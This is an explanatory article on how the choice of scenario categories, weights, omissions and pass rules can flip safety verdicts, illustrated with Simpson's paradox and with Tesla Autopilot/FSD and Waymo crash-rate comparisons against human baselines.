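# How the Choice of Scenario Categories Decides Whether an AI Evaluation Shows Safety

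## How categories and weights turn test results into a verdict

Evaluators test an AI system to estimate how it will behave in use. They collect situations or inputs, run the system on them, count the failures and report a rate. They usually divide the results into classes. People who assess automated driving separate freeways from city streets, and people who test a language model (a program that answers text with text) separate requests about self-harm from requests about weapons. The list of classes is a *scenario taxonomy*, and each class is a *category*. Each category has a *weight*, which is how much it counts in the overall score. Developers, regulators and buyers then treat that score as a verdict on whether the system is safe enough to release.

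The same system, with the same recorded failures, can be judged safe or unsafe depending on how the scenarios are divided into categories and how much weight each category gets. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a medical example with real patients and only two categories.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared treatments for kidney stones. Of the patients, 350 had open surgery and 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation that removes the stone through a small incision. A treatment counted as a success if the stone was gone or smaller than 2 millimeters three months later. Open surgery succeeded in 273 patients (78%) and the keyhole operation in 289 (83%). The keyhole operation also cost about half as much, so it seems the better choice on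 these figures.

The machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou, in *Confounding*, sets out the same patients by the size of their stones:

| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 81 of 87 (93%) | 192 of 263 (73%) | 273 of 350 (78%) |
| Keyhole operation | 234 of 270 (87%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery on both small and large kidney stones, but worse overall. This happened because doctors wanted to spare patients a major operation, so they kept open surgery mostly for large stones, which are harder to treat by either method. Three quarters of the open surgery patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the keyhole patients.

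A system's *mix* is the share of its cases in each category. Its *pooled rate* is its failures divided by its cases across all categories (or successes divided by cases, as with the stones). *Simpson's paradox* occurs when one system does better than another in every category but has a worse pooled rate because their mixes differ. It is named after the statistician Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had published related effects around 1900, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) recounts a comparison from the 1980s in which Sweden had a higher overall death rate than Costa Rica (9.29 per thousand against 8.12) but a lower one in every age group. Half of Costa Rica's inhabitants were under 20.

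### Splitting the difference in two

Call the two systems A and B. In category k, let a_k be A's rate and b_k be B's rate. Let p_k be the share of A's cases that falls in category k, and q_k the share of B's. Each pooled rate is then a weighted sum of category rates, with the mix supplying the weights:

A's pooled rate = Σ p_k a_k

B's pooled rate = Σ q_k b_k

To see why the pooled rates differ, imagine B facing A's cases. It would score Σ p_k b_k. Adding and subtracting that quantity gives

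A − B = Σ p_k (a_k − b_k) + Σ (p_k − q_k) b_k

The first sum, the *performance term*, measures how much better A does than B on the cases A had. The second, the *mix term*, measures how much of the gap comes from the two systems having different cases.

For the stones, let A be open surgery. If the keyhole operation had treated the same share of large stones as open surgery, at its own success rates for each size, it would have succeeded 73.2% of the time. Open surgery succeeded 78.0% of the time on that mix, so the performance term is +4.8 percentage points. The keyhole operation's actual success rate was 82.6%, on an easier mix, so the mix term is 73.2 − 82.6, or −9.4 points. The two terms add up to open surgery's 4.6-point deficit in the pooled rates. Open surgery was the more successful treatment, but its pooled rate was lower because the effect of its harder mix of patients was about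 twice as large as its advantage in performance.

With only two categories, the mix term of 9.4 points is the product of two differences. The treatments' shares of large stones differ by 52 percentage points, and the keyhole operation succeeds 18 points less often on large stones than on small ones. The term would be zero if the categories were equally hard or if both treatments faced them in the same proportions. A reversal would have been impossible if open surgery had done better on its worst category than the keyhole operation did on its best, because a weighted average cannot fall outside the range of the rates that go into it.

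The sizes of the two terms depend on which group's mix is used to calculate them. With the keyhole patients' mix instead, the performance term is +5.9 and the mix term is −10.5. Analysts often avoid this problem by *standardization*, which means recomputing both rates as if both systems had faced the same mix. If that mix is all 700 patients together, 51% of them with small stones, open surgery comes to 83.3% and the keyhole operation to 77.9%, which are nearly the original pooled rates with the two operations swapped.

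Anyone who controls which cases a system encounters also controls the mix term. Charpentier illustrates this with invented numbers for hospital rankings. One hospital loses 60% of its frail patients and 20% of its healthy ones. A second loses 70% and 30%, yet its overall death rate is 40%, compared with 50% at the first, because three quarters of its patients arrive healthy. A hospital can therefore improve its ranking by turning frail patients away, and a company that decides where its cars drive can do much the same by avoiding difficult roads.

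### When both systems take the same test

Many AI evaluations use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. If both systems face the same items with the same weights, then p_k equals q_k in every category, so the mix term is zero and strict Simpson's paradox cannot occur. If both treatments had been used on the same mix of stones, with the success rates in the table, open surgery would have led by between 4.3 points (all large stones) and 6.4 points (all small stones).

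A benchmark on which one model leads overall but trails in some category is therefore not an example of the paradox, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, requires the relationship to reverse in *all* the categories. The overall ranking on such a benchmark depends on how the categories are weighted, which is a more ordinary problem but can be just as bad for safety purposes. Suppose two hypothetical language models take the same test. Model A gives an unsafe answer to 2% of requests about self-harm and 10% of requests about weapons. Model B does so for 6% and 5%. With equal weights, A's overall rate is 6.0% and B's is 5.5%, so B looks safer. If self-harm counts for 70% of the score, A's rate is 4.4% and B's is 5.7%, so A looks safer. The ranking changes when the weight on self-harm passes five ninths. At exactly that weight, both models score about 5.6%, and a reader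 who sees only the overall score would conclude that they are equally safe, even though A does better on self-harm and B does better on weapons.

So the ranking depends on the weights whenever neither system does better in every category. This would be true even if we knew both models' rates in the example exactly.

Medical and statistical papers often compare systems by odds ratios (the odds of failure for one system divided by the odds for the other). A pooled odds ratio can fall outside the range of the category odds ratios even when both systems face the same mix of categories. Suppose A fails 50% of the time and B 10% in one category, and A fails 90% and B 50% in another of the same size. The odds ratio is 9 in both. When the two categories are pooled, A fails 70% of the time and B 30%, so A still does worse, but the odds ratio is about 5.4. The pooled difference in failure rates stays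 within the range of the category differences when the mixes match, which is a good reason to prefer rate differences.

### The reference class problem

People use failure rates to judge how likely something is to go wrong in a future case, such as a patient's upcoming operation or tomorrow's drive. To do this, they need a *reference class*, the group of cases whose failure rate they apply to the new case. But every case belongs to many groups, and their failure rates differ.

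The Victorian logician John Venn supposed that nine in ten English people come to harm by living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with consumption benefit from it. These figures can both be true, but they support opposite choices for an English person with consumption. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the problem its modern form in the twentieth century, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice, but narrower classes hold fewer cases, so there are soon too few for reliable statistics. The 87 surgical patients with small stones had only six failures among them, and five more yes-or-no traits would divide those patients into 32 classes with an average of fewer than three people each. The narrowest class of all contains only the case itself. In Venn's example the advice fails sooner, because neither "English" nor "consumptive"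 is narrower than the other and there may be no figures for people who are both.

In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the reference class problem arise under rival accounts of probability as well as under the view that probability is frequency. His remedy is to treat conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. If he is right, the claim "this system fails once in ten thousand cases" is incomplete until someone specifies which cases. Some computer scientists argue that the problem eases when a system makes predictions at scale, but it remains for a single case.

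Analysts also have many classes to choose from. Reversals are uncommon in any one randomly generated table, with a frequency of 3% or less in simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a rich data set yields many tables. In *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025) note that the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the number of recorded attributes. They also found that between 20.3% and 47.8% of the reversals in their real data sets repeated another reversal under a different description, so a long list of reversals may contain fewer separate discoveries than its length suggests.

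### Which table to act on

The finer table is the better guide in the kidney stone example, but not in every case. Lindley and Novick (1979) showed this in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* by pairing one set of numbers with two different stories.

In their medical story, 40 patients get a treatment and 40 do not. Half of the treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the untreated. But among men, 60% of the treated and 70% of the untreated recover, and among women, 20% and 30% do. The treatment looks ten points better overall, even though it is ten points worse for each sex, because three quarters of the treated patients are men, who recover more often anyway. A doctor should rely on the results split by sex and withhold the treatment, since both men and women do better without it. This holds even when the doctor does not know a patient's sex.

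The same numbers can describe a farming example in which the treated patients become a white variety of some plant, the untreated patients become a black variety, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. The white variety does better by ten points overall, but worse by ten points among tall plants and among short plants. A farmer should sow the white variety, because three quarters of white plants grow tall, tall plants yield well, and the farmer can't make black plants grow tall. Height is part of how the white variety gets its result, so comparing white and black plants of the same height leaves out its main advantage.

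The same figures support opposite decisions, so no procedure that uses only the figures can choose between the tables. Lindley and Novick argued that the choice also requires a judgment about which units are exchangeable, meaning roughly that swapping them would leave one's expectations unchanged. They considered talking about causes instead but decided against it because they thought nobody had defined "cause" well enough.

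In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Judea Pearl (2013) argues that the decision to split results into groups depends entirely on causes, and reports that Lindley later regretted avoiding them. Pearl's rule, the back-door criterion, allows an analyst to split on a variable if the treatment does not affect it and if splitting on it blocks every path that links treatment and outcome through a cause of the treatment. A patient's sex meets both conditions, since it influenced who got treated and the treatment did not alter it, but plant height fails the first because the variety influences it. Pearl also proves that an action that raises the chance of success in every group must raise it overall, provided that the action does not change the groups' relative sizes. This explains why the medical story feels impossible at first, since giving a drug does not change how many patients are men or women.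 The theorem does not cover the plant example, because sowing white seed changes how many plants are tall.

Lindley and Novick had offered a simpler test, which was to consider only factors that exist before anyone assigns the treatment. This is a good rule of thumb, but Pearl shows that it can fail. A variable can come before the treatment and still be the result of two hidden causes, one that also influences the treatment and one that also influences the outcome. Splitting the data by that variable then creates an association between treatment and outcome where there was none.

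The plant mistake is also easy to make with machines. Suppose an automated car brakes earlier than a human driver would, so the crashes it fails to avoid happen at lower speed. Comparing injuries per crash at the same impact speed removes the benefit of braking early from the comparison. Impact speed plays the same role here as height in the plant example.

Stone size, on the other hand, was there before the operation and guided the doctors' choice, so the split table is the one to trust, though it could still mislead. Bottou points out that an experienced surgeon's availability could have affected both the choice of operation and its outcome, and that nobody can now tell whether accounting for it would reverse the result again. Pearl describes a chain of variables in which each further adjustment reverses the answer. Assigning treatments at random would remove the worry, because neither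 stone size nor the surgeon's availability would influence which treatment a patient received. Most of the records that bear on AI safety did not come from random assignment.

Whether to split results by category sometimes depends on the question. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments that Charpentier tabulates, but they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Someone asking whether departments treated men and women alike should compare admission rates within each department. The combined rates are the right comparison for whether women got into Berkeley less often, because the choice of department is one of the ways the difference arose.

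### The evaluator's four choices

Four decisions largely determine how test results become a verdict. One is where to draw the boundaries between categories. Moving a boundary can raise or lower the averages on both sides of it. For example, between 1992 and 2002 the average verbal score on the SAT, an American college admission test, rose from 501 to 516, but it fell among students with every grade from A+ (619 to 607) down to C (434 to 424). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this to grade inflation, which moved the best students in each grade up to the next and lowered the average in both. Similarly, an evaluator who relabels the hardest "moderate" cases as "severe" can improve a system's record in both categories without any change to the system. And if every category counts equally, splitting one in two doubles its weight in the result.

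Choosing weights is a separate decision from choosing categories. Even if the evaluator never specifies weights, a plain pooled rate weights each category by the number of items in it. Weights can be based on real use, the harm a failure would do, or convenience, and the choice can determine which system scores better, as in the comparison of the two language models.

Omissions are harder to see. Leaving a category out gives it a weight of zero, but readers can't correct this by recomputing the score with different weights, because they have no rate for the missing category. If the London doctors had recorded results only for small stones, nobody could have later calculated the 73% and 69% success rates for large stones.

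The remaining choice is the pass rule, which can apply the limit to the average or to the worst category. Suppose the limit is a 7% failure rate. Model A, with its 2% and 10%, passes on the average and fails on its worst category, while Model B, with 6% and 5%, passes on both. The worst-category rule seems better suited to safety because a good record on one danger can't offset a bad record on another, but adding categories makes a safe system more likely to fail by chance. For example, if a system has a true failure rate of 2% in every category and is tested on 50 items in each of 20 categories, the chance that at least one category shows four or more failures, and so exceeds the 7% limit, is about 30%.

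## Tesla Autopilot crash rates and the type of road

Drivers use driver assistance systems mostly on freeways, where cars crash less often per mile. The crash rates with the system on and off therefore come from different mixes of roads, much as the kidney stone figures came from different mixes of patients.

In 2018 Tesla began publishing a quarterly report on Autopilot, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. The reports gave the average number of miles between crashes for Teslas using Autopilot, and for Teslas that people drove themselves with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. In every quarter, the Teslas using Autopilot averaged more miles between crashes, by a factor of 1.46 to 2.35. Tesla did not publish the number of crashes, the total miles or the types of road.

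*Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) reanalyzed Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021. Tesla's figures implied that the crash rate was 43% lower with Autopilot than with active safety features alone. After Goodall adjusted for road type, it was 10% lower. Both numbers are out of date, because Tesla has since changed the software and the way it reports crashes.

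The abstract of Goodall's preprint mistakenly labels the two modes Level 3 and Level 2 on the industry's scale of driving automation. Autopilot is Level 2, meaning the driver must supervise it at all times, and the body of the paper classifies it correctly.

### Where the adjustment came from

Goodall had to take the road data from two other studies. One, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, for 323,384 miles. In that study, 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the miles people drove themselves. The other study recorded about 3,500 people driving their own cars between 2012 and 2014. Their age-weighted crash rate was 386 per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as high. These rates count only crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police.

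Both inputs have weaknesses. Twenty-eight cars is a small sample, and much of their driving took place around Boston before Tesla's first report. The MIT data recorded speed limits but not road types, so Goodall counted any road with a limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway, although some of these roads have ordinary junctions. The figure of 2.01 comes from people driving older cars without Autopilot, and Goodall had to assume that it also held for Teslas, whether Autopilot was on or off.

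### The standardization step by step

Let the freeway crash rate be 1, so that the rate on other roads is 2.01. The crash rate to expect from each mix of roads, before considering any effect of Autopilot, is then

Autopilot's roads: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.071

Comparison roads: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.707

The comparison cars drove on roads that were 1.594 times as dangerous as Autopilot's (1.707 ÷ 1.071). Autopilot's reported crash rate was 57% of theirs. Correcting for the roads gives 0.57 × 1.594 = 0.909, so Autopilot's crash rate was about 9% lower on equally dangerous roads. Goodall's 10% is the average over eleven quarters, and the small difference is due to rounding. As in the kidney stone example, the 43-point gap splits into a mix term of about 37 points and a performance term of about 6.

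Goodall also recalculated both rates for a third mix, the 28% freeway driving in the study of human drivers. This raises Autopilot's rate by about 61% and the comparison rate by about 1%. Unlike in the kidney stone example, the gap between the adjusted rates is the same whichever mix is applied to both, because the method assumes that other roads are 2.01 times as dangerous as freeways in both modes. For the same reason, the method could not have shown whether Autopilot was good on freeways and bad on city streets.

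The result is sensitive to the inputs. If the crash rate on other roads were more than about 2.3 times the freeway rate, instead of 2.01 times, Autopilot would have a higher crash rate than driving without it. Goodall also cites studies of similar systems, in which freeways accounted for between 81% and 99% of the driving done with the system on. Replacing Autopilot's 93% with 81% gives a gap of 18%, and replacing it with 99% gives a gap of 4%.

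The gap also varied by quarter. Autopilot's adjusted crash rate was 7% higher than the comparison rate in the second quarter of 2019 and 9% higher in the fourth, but 32% lower in the first quarter of 2020. Without Tesla's crash counts, outsiders can't tell how much of this variation was due to chance.

### Counting only the crashes that set off an airbag

The figure of 2.01 depends on which crashes count. Goodall's paper also gives crash rates by road for other levels of severity, and the same standardization works with each of them. Goodall did not do these other calculations, but they follow from the paper's numbers:

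| Crashes counted | Freeway rate per 100 million miles | Rate on other roads | Autopilot's crash rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag deployed | 29 | 26 | 47% lower |
| Severe (airbag, injury, rollover or large change of speed) | 160 | 293 | 15% lower |
| Severe or police-reportable | 386 | 776 | 9% lower |
| All, including minor | 955 | 3,231 | 30% higher |

In the airbag row, the crash rate on other roads is 26 ÷ 29, or 0.90, times the freeway rate, so Autopilot's roads were slightly more dangerous than the comparison roads. Adjusting for road type therefore widens the gap from 43% to about 47% instead of narrowing it. With all crashes included, other roads have 3.4 times the freeway rate, and Autopilot looks worse than driving without it. Tesla's figures and the road categories are the same in every row, so the outcome category, meaning the kind of crash that counts as a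 failure, can matter as much as the road category.

Tesla's reports don't clearly match any one row. Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag or other active restraint deployed, which it said included nearly every crash above about 12 mph. Goodall judged "severe or police-reportable" to be the closest match. But Teslas without Autopilot averaged about 49 crashes per 100 million miles, which is much closer to the human drivers' overall rate for airbag crashes (27) than for severe or police-reportable ones (668). This suggests that Tesla was mostly counting airbag crashes.

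The airbag row is also the least reliable. A rate of 27 per 100 million miles over about 35 million miles of driving means roughly nine crashes, of which perhaps three were on freeways. With so few crashes, the true ratio of the crash rate on other roads to the rate on freeways could be well below 1 or above 3. The 47% shows how much the definition matters, but it is a poor estimate of Autopilot's benefit.

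### Driver age and later data

Goodall also adjusted for age. In a 2018 survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers in the United States, and drivers that young crash at about twice the average rate. Recalculating Tesla's crash rates for the national mix of ages raises them by about 11%. The adjustment matters when comparing Teslas with the general public, but it hardly affects the comparison between Autopilot and active safety features, because Goodall applied the same age distribution to both.

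A later analysis was more favorable to Autopilot. *Assessing the Impact of Driver Assistance Technology* (Lennox, Scully and colleagues, 2024) used newer Tesla data to compare Autopilot's crash rate with an estimate of Tesla's highway crash rate without Autopilot. Autopilot's rate was lower throughout, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.027) and grew over time. Lennox and colleagues work for the consulting firm Exponent, and they still relied on Goodall's method to estimate the effect of road type. Tesla had also redefined its comparison group in 2021, and Goodall had warned that the new rates could not be compared with the old ones.

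### Tesla's figures by road type

Tesla now reports mainly on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also drives on city streets. Despite the name, FSD is also a Level 2 system. According to InsideEVs (2025), Tesla was still publishing a combined Autopilot figure of one crash per 6.36 million miles in the third quarter of 2025 and comparing it with the US average. In November 2025 it began reporting FSD separately and splitting the figures between highways and other roads.

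Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, gives more detail. It covers North American driving from January to October 2025 and divides it into four classes of road. "Highway" means a road with limited access, such as a freeway. A major collision is one in which an airbag or a similar one-use restraint deployed.

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
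|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

"Manual" means that a person was driving a Tesla with active safety features. FSD's pooled crash rate is 61% lower than the manual rate. Adjusting FSD's rate to the manual drivers' mix of highways and other roads reduces the gap to 53%, and using all four road classes reduces it to 48%. These percentages are calculated from Tesla's counts. The four classes reduce the gap further because, away from highways, people use FSD more on arterials and less on local streets, where crashes are most frequent.

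So road type explains much less of FSD's advantage than it did of Autopilot's. This evidence is better than the old reports' because it includes 382 major collisions with FSD and 12,668 without, and because Tesla measured both miles and collisions on each class of road.

The new data also bear on the airbag puzzle. In 2025, manually driven Teslas had 3.5 times as many airbag crashes per mile off highways as on them, whereas the nine or so crashes in Goodall's source gave a ratio of 0.9. If the right ratio in 2018 to 2021 had been 3.5, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate would have been about a third higher than the comparison rate. This is a good reason to doubt the 47%, but it doesn't correct Goodall's result, because Tesla defines highways more narrowly than Goodall does and traffic changed in between.

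The remaining 48% difference might shrink or disappear if the data were split further. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust the fleet figures for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation. All of these could influence when people turn FSD on. Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch off and is also difficult for human drivers. If the driver takes over for the most dangerous minutes of a trip, those minutes count as manual driving. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, concludes that a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous.

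There is also a dispute over which crashes to attribute to FSD. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if it was active at any point in the five seconds before the crash, which Tesla says allows drivers time to notice a hazard and take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, uses 30 seconds for its own crash reports. The choice could matter because FSD has so few crashes. Moving 100 crashes from manual driving to FSD would raise FSD's pooled rate by 26% and lower the manual rate by less than 1%. Still, FSD's crash count would have to nearly double to remove the 48% gap, and the longer window seems unlikely to add that many.

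### The comparison with the average US driver

Tesla's best-known claims compare FSD with the US average. In November 2025 it advertised seven times fewer major collisions, and by November 2026 it advertised nine times fewer. The advantage is much smaller when Tesla compares FSD with its own manually driven cars. Koopman calculated from the November 2025 report that, on highways, Teslas went 1.8 times as far between major collisions with FSD as with active safety features alone.

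Much of the difference comes from the definition of a crash. Tesla counts crashes of its own cars when a restraint deploys, but for the US average it counts vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle had to be towed. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, to recalculate an earlier Tesla claim that cars using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. When Benedetti counted airbag crashes on both sides, they went about three times as far. The same correction would reduce "seven times" to a little over two.

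The age of the cars is another problem. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle is 12.8, and most manufacturers have added crash-preventing features in the years between. Ten of the eleven traffic safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called the result misleading marketing. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

Tesla defends its method in a published explanation. It calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas "the most direct and statistically valid" one, because the same sensors record both sides, and treats the US average as additional support. It chose tow-away crashes because the main alternatives were further from its own definition. One federal database consists mostly of crashes with only property damage, and another covers only fatal crashes. Tesla also points out that many crashes are never reported to the police, which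 makes the average driver look safer than they are. These points are reasonable, and Tesla is right to prefer the comparison with manually driven Teslas. But they don't explain why it didn't use the airbag crashes recorded in the same federal data, as Benedetti did.

The division of the US average into highways and other roads is weaker than it looks. The federal data have no matching breakdown, so Tesla takes the proportions from its own manually driven cars. If those cars crash on highways at, say, 40% of their overall rate, Tesla assumes that the average American does too. It follows that

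FSD highway rate ÷ US highway estimate = (FSD highway rate ÷ manual Tesla highway rate) × (manual Tesla overall rate ÷ US average)

The last factor is the same for every type of road, so splitting the US average this way adds no information about where other Americans crash. Any mismatch in crash definitions or vehicle age also carries over to both halves.

### When the mix changes over time

A changing mix of roads can also make a system look worse. The critical newsletter Motorhead (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36% in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. Even if FSD's crash rate on each type of road had stayed at its 2025 level, this shift would have raised the pooled rate by about 7%. Motorhead also reports that, over a year, crashes with airbags deployed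 in Teslas using driver assistance rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere. These figures compare numbers of crashes, so we cannot tell whether the system became more dangerous without knowing the miles driven on each type of road.

FSD has had too few crashes in Europe to support a firm conclusion. In July 2026 Tesla said that FSD was more than 5.2 times as safe as manual driving there. IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026) reports that FSD had by then recorded six collisions off highways and no major ones on highways. By September Tesla's claim was 4.1 times, based on three collisions on highways and nine on other roads, according to EVwire. Adjusting FSD's results to the manual drivers' mix of roads reduces 4.1 to about 3.1. With only twelve collisions, chance alone means the unadjusted figure could be anywhere between roughly 2 and 8.

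NHTSA's crash reports are not enough to settle these questions, because the agency does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect miles driven, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, along with the method behind any public claim about safety. If companies reported miles and crashes separately for each type of road, outsiders could standardize the crash rates without relying on the mix of road types from 28 cars.

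## Waymo and human drivers compared by city, road and crash type

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis. They are Level 4 on the industry's scale, which means they need no human supervision in the places and conditions they are designed for. Waymo publishes how many miles its driverless cars cover in each city, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate directly. It is harder to estimate the *human baseline*, the crash rate of human drivers that researchers compare with Waymo's.

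### How researchers build a human baseline

In *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023) explain how to build a baseline from police records and official estimates of miles driven. All of them work for Waymo, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Crash rates for Waymo and human drivers are comparable only if they count the same thing. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 per million miles. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the number of vehicles that crashed was higher, at 10.5 million, or 3.3 per million miles. A taxi company counts each time one of its own cars crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Scanlon and colleagues list five earlier publications that used the number of crashes instead. With that mistake, a fleet that crashes exactly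 as often as human drivers appears to crash 78% more often.

The vehicles and roads have to match too. Waymo uses passenger cars, and its public service did not use freeways at the time, so the human baseline leaves out heavy trucks, motorcycles and freeway driving. Leaving out the other vehicles raises the national crash rate by 4%, and leaving out freeways raises it by a further 19%. Leaving out freeways has a larger effect in San Francisco, where it raises the rate from 4.39 to 5.86 crashes per million miles. A driverless taxi that crashed 4.39 times per million miles on San Francisco's streets would match the human average for all roads, but its rate would be 25% lower than the human rate on the same type of road.

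Location matters most. These are the rates for passenger vehicles on surface streets, meaning all roads except freeways, in 2022:

| Area | All police-reported crashes, per million miles | Crashes with a reported injury | Crashes with an airbag deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.10 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| Maricopa County (Phoenix) | 4.31 | 1.24 | 1.32 |
| Los Angeles County | 3.39 | 1.54 | 1.17 |
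| San Francisco County | 5.86 | 3.98 | 1.79 |

San Francisco's injury rate is 3.3 times the national rate, so a national baseline would make any system that drives there look much worse than it is.

Los Angeles drivers appear safer than the national average in the first column and more dangerous in the other two. This is probably because California requires police to send injury crashes to the state database but not crashes that only damage property. Injury crashes make up 29% of the crash rate nationally, 46% in Los Angeles and 68% in San Francisco. Many minor crashes in the two California counties probably never reached the database, although Scanlon and colleagues could not confirm this.

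Human drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police. NHTSA estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported, whereas companies with driverless cars had to report almost any contact. Researchers can correct for this by scaling up the human figures. Dividing the injury-crash rate by 0.68 raises the baseline by 47%. The correction for minor crashes is very uncertain, because the national rate is 8.9 per million miles with NHTSA's estimate and 19.8 with another study's. Scanlon and colleagues therefore prefer to compare only severe crashes, such as those that set off an airbag. They advise against using crashes in which a vehicle was towed, because a company may tow a driverless car that has only a damaged sensor.

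These baselines include drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. They are appropriate for estimating how many crashes Waymo prevents by replacing average drivers, but they don't show whether Waymo is as safe as a sober, attentive driver. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) instead uses a baseline of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, whose work is more similar to Waymo's. However, ride-hail companies have no common standard for which minor crashes to report.

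### Separate baselines for freeways

Waymo's researchers later published separate baselines for freeways and surface streets in five urban areas. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) reports injury crash rates 1.7 to 2.8 times as high on surface streets as on freeways. A baseline that combines all roads would therefore make a system that drives only on freeways look safer, compared with human drivers, than it is.

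Fatal crash rates on freeways also vary by city. Phoenix had about 5 vehicles in fatal freeway crashes per billion miles, and Atlanta had about 14. If a system operating in Phoenix matched the Atlanta rate, it would be in fatal crashes nearly three times as often per mile as the drivers around it, but a comparison with Atlanta's drivers would show no difference.

### The insurance institute's study

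The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA for July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents after duplicates were removed. They then excluded incidents that happened on private property, under manual control or without a real crash, leaving 736.

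Teoh and colleagues scaled down the automated figures instead of scaling up the human ones. They read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the car. They answered yes for 80 incidents, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They kept the maybes, which raises the automated cars' crash count. The reports mention police involvement in 68% of the yes cases, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes, so the judgments seem reasonable.

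The result depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 "yes" or "maybe" crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), which is the study's headline result. Counting only the 25 "yes" crashes would make it 88% lower, while counting all 372 driverless incidents would make it 83% higher. This last comparison would be unfair because it includes every Waymo incident, however minor, but only the human crashes that were reported to police.

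The results differ by city. The injury column here follows from the study's crash counts:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference, all crashes | Difference, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 82% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
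| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher | No Waymo injuries |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 81% lower |

A resident can learn almost nothing from the Austin result because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo had two, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate.

The pooled figure also compares miles driven in different mixes of cities. Phoenix accounts for 56% of Waymo's miles and 43% of the human miles, while Los Angeles accounts for 10% of Waymo's and 41% of the human miles. Recalculating the human rate for Waymo's mix of cities lowers it from 4.06 to 3.84, which narrows the gap only from 68% to 67%. The mix of cities therefore matters little here, unlike the mix of roads in the old Autopilot figures.

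The average reduction mostly reflects Phoenix, which accounts for about two thirds of the crashes that human drivers would have had on Waymo's miles. It slightly understates the reduction in Phoenix and is roughly twice the reduction shown for San Francisco. It is close to the Los Angeles result, but that result is based on only six crashes, so the true reduction there could be anywhere from about 37% to 89%.

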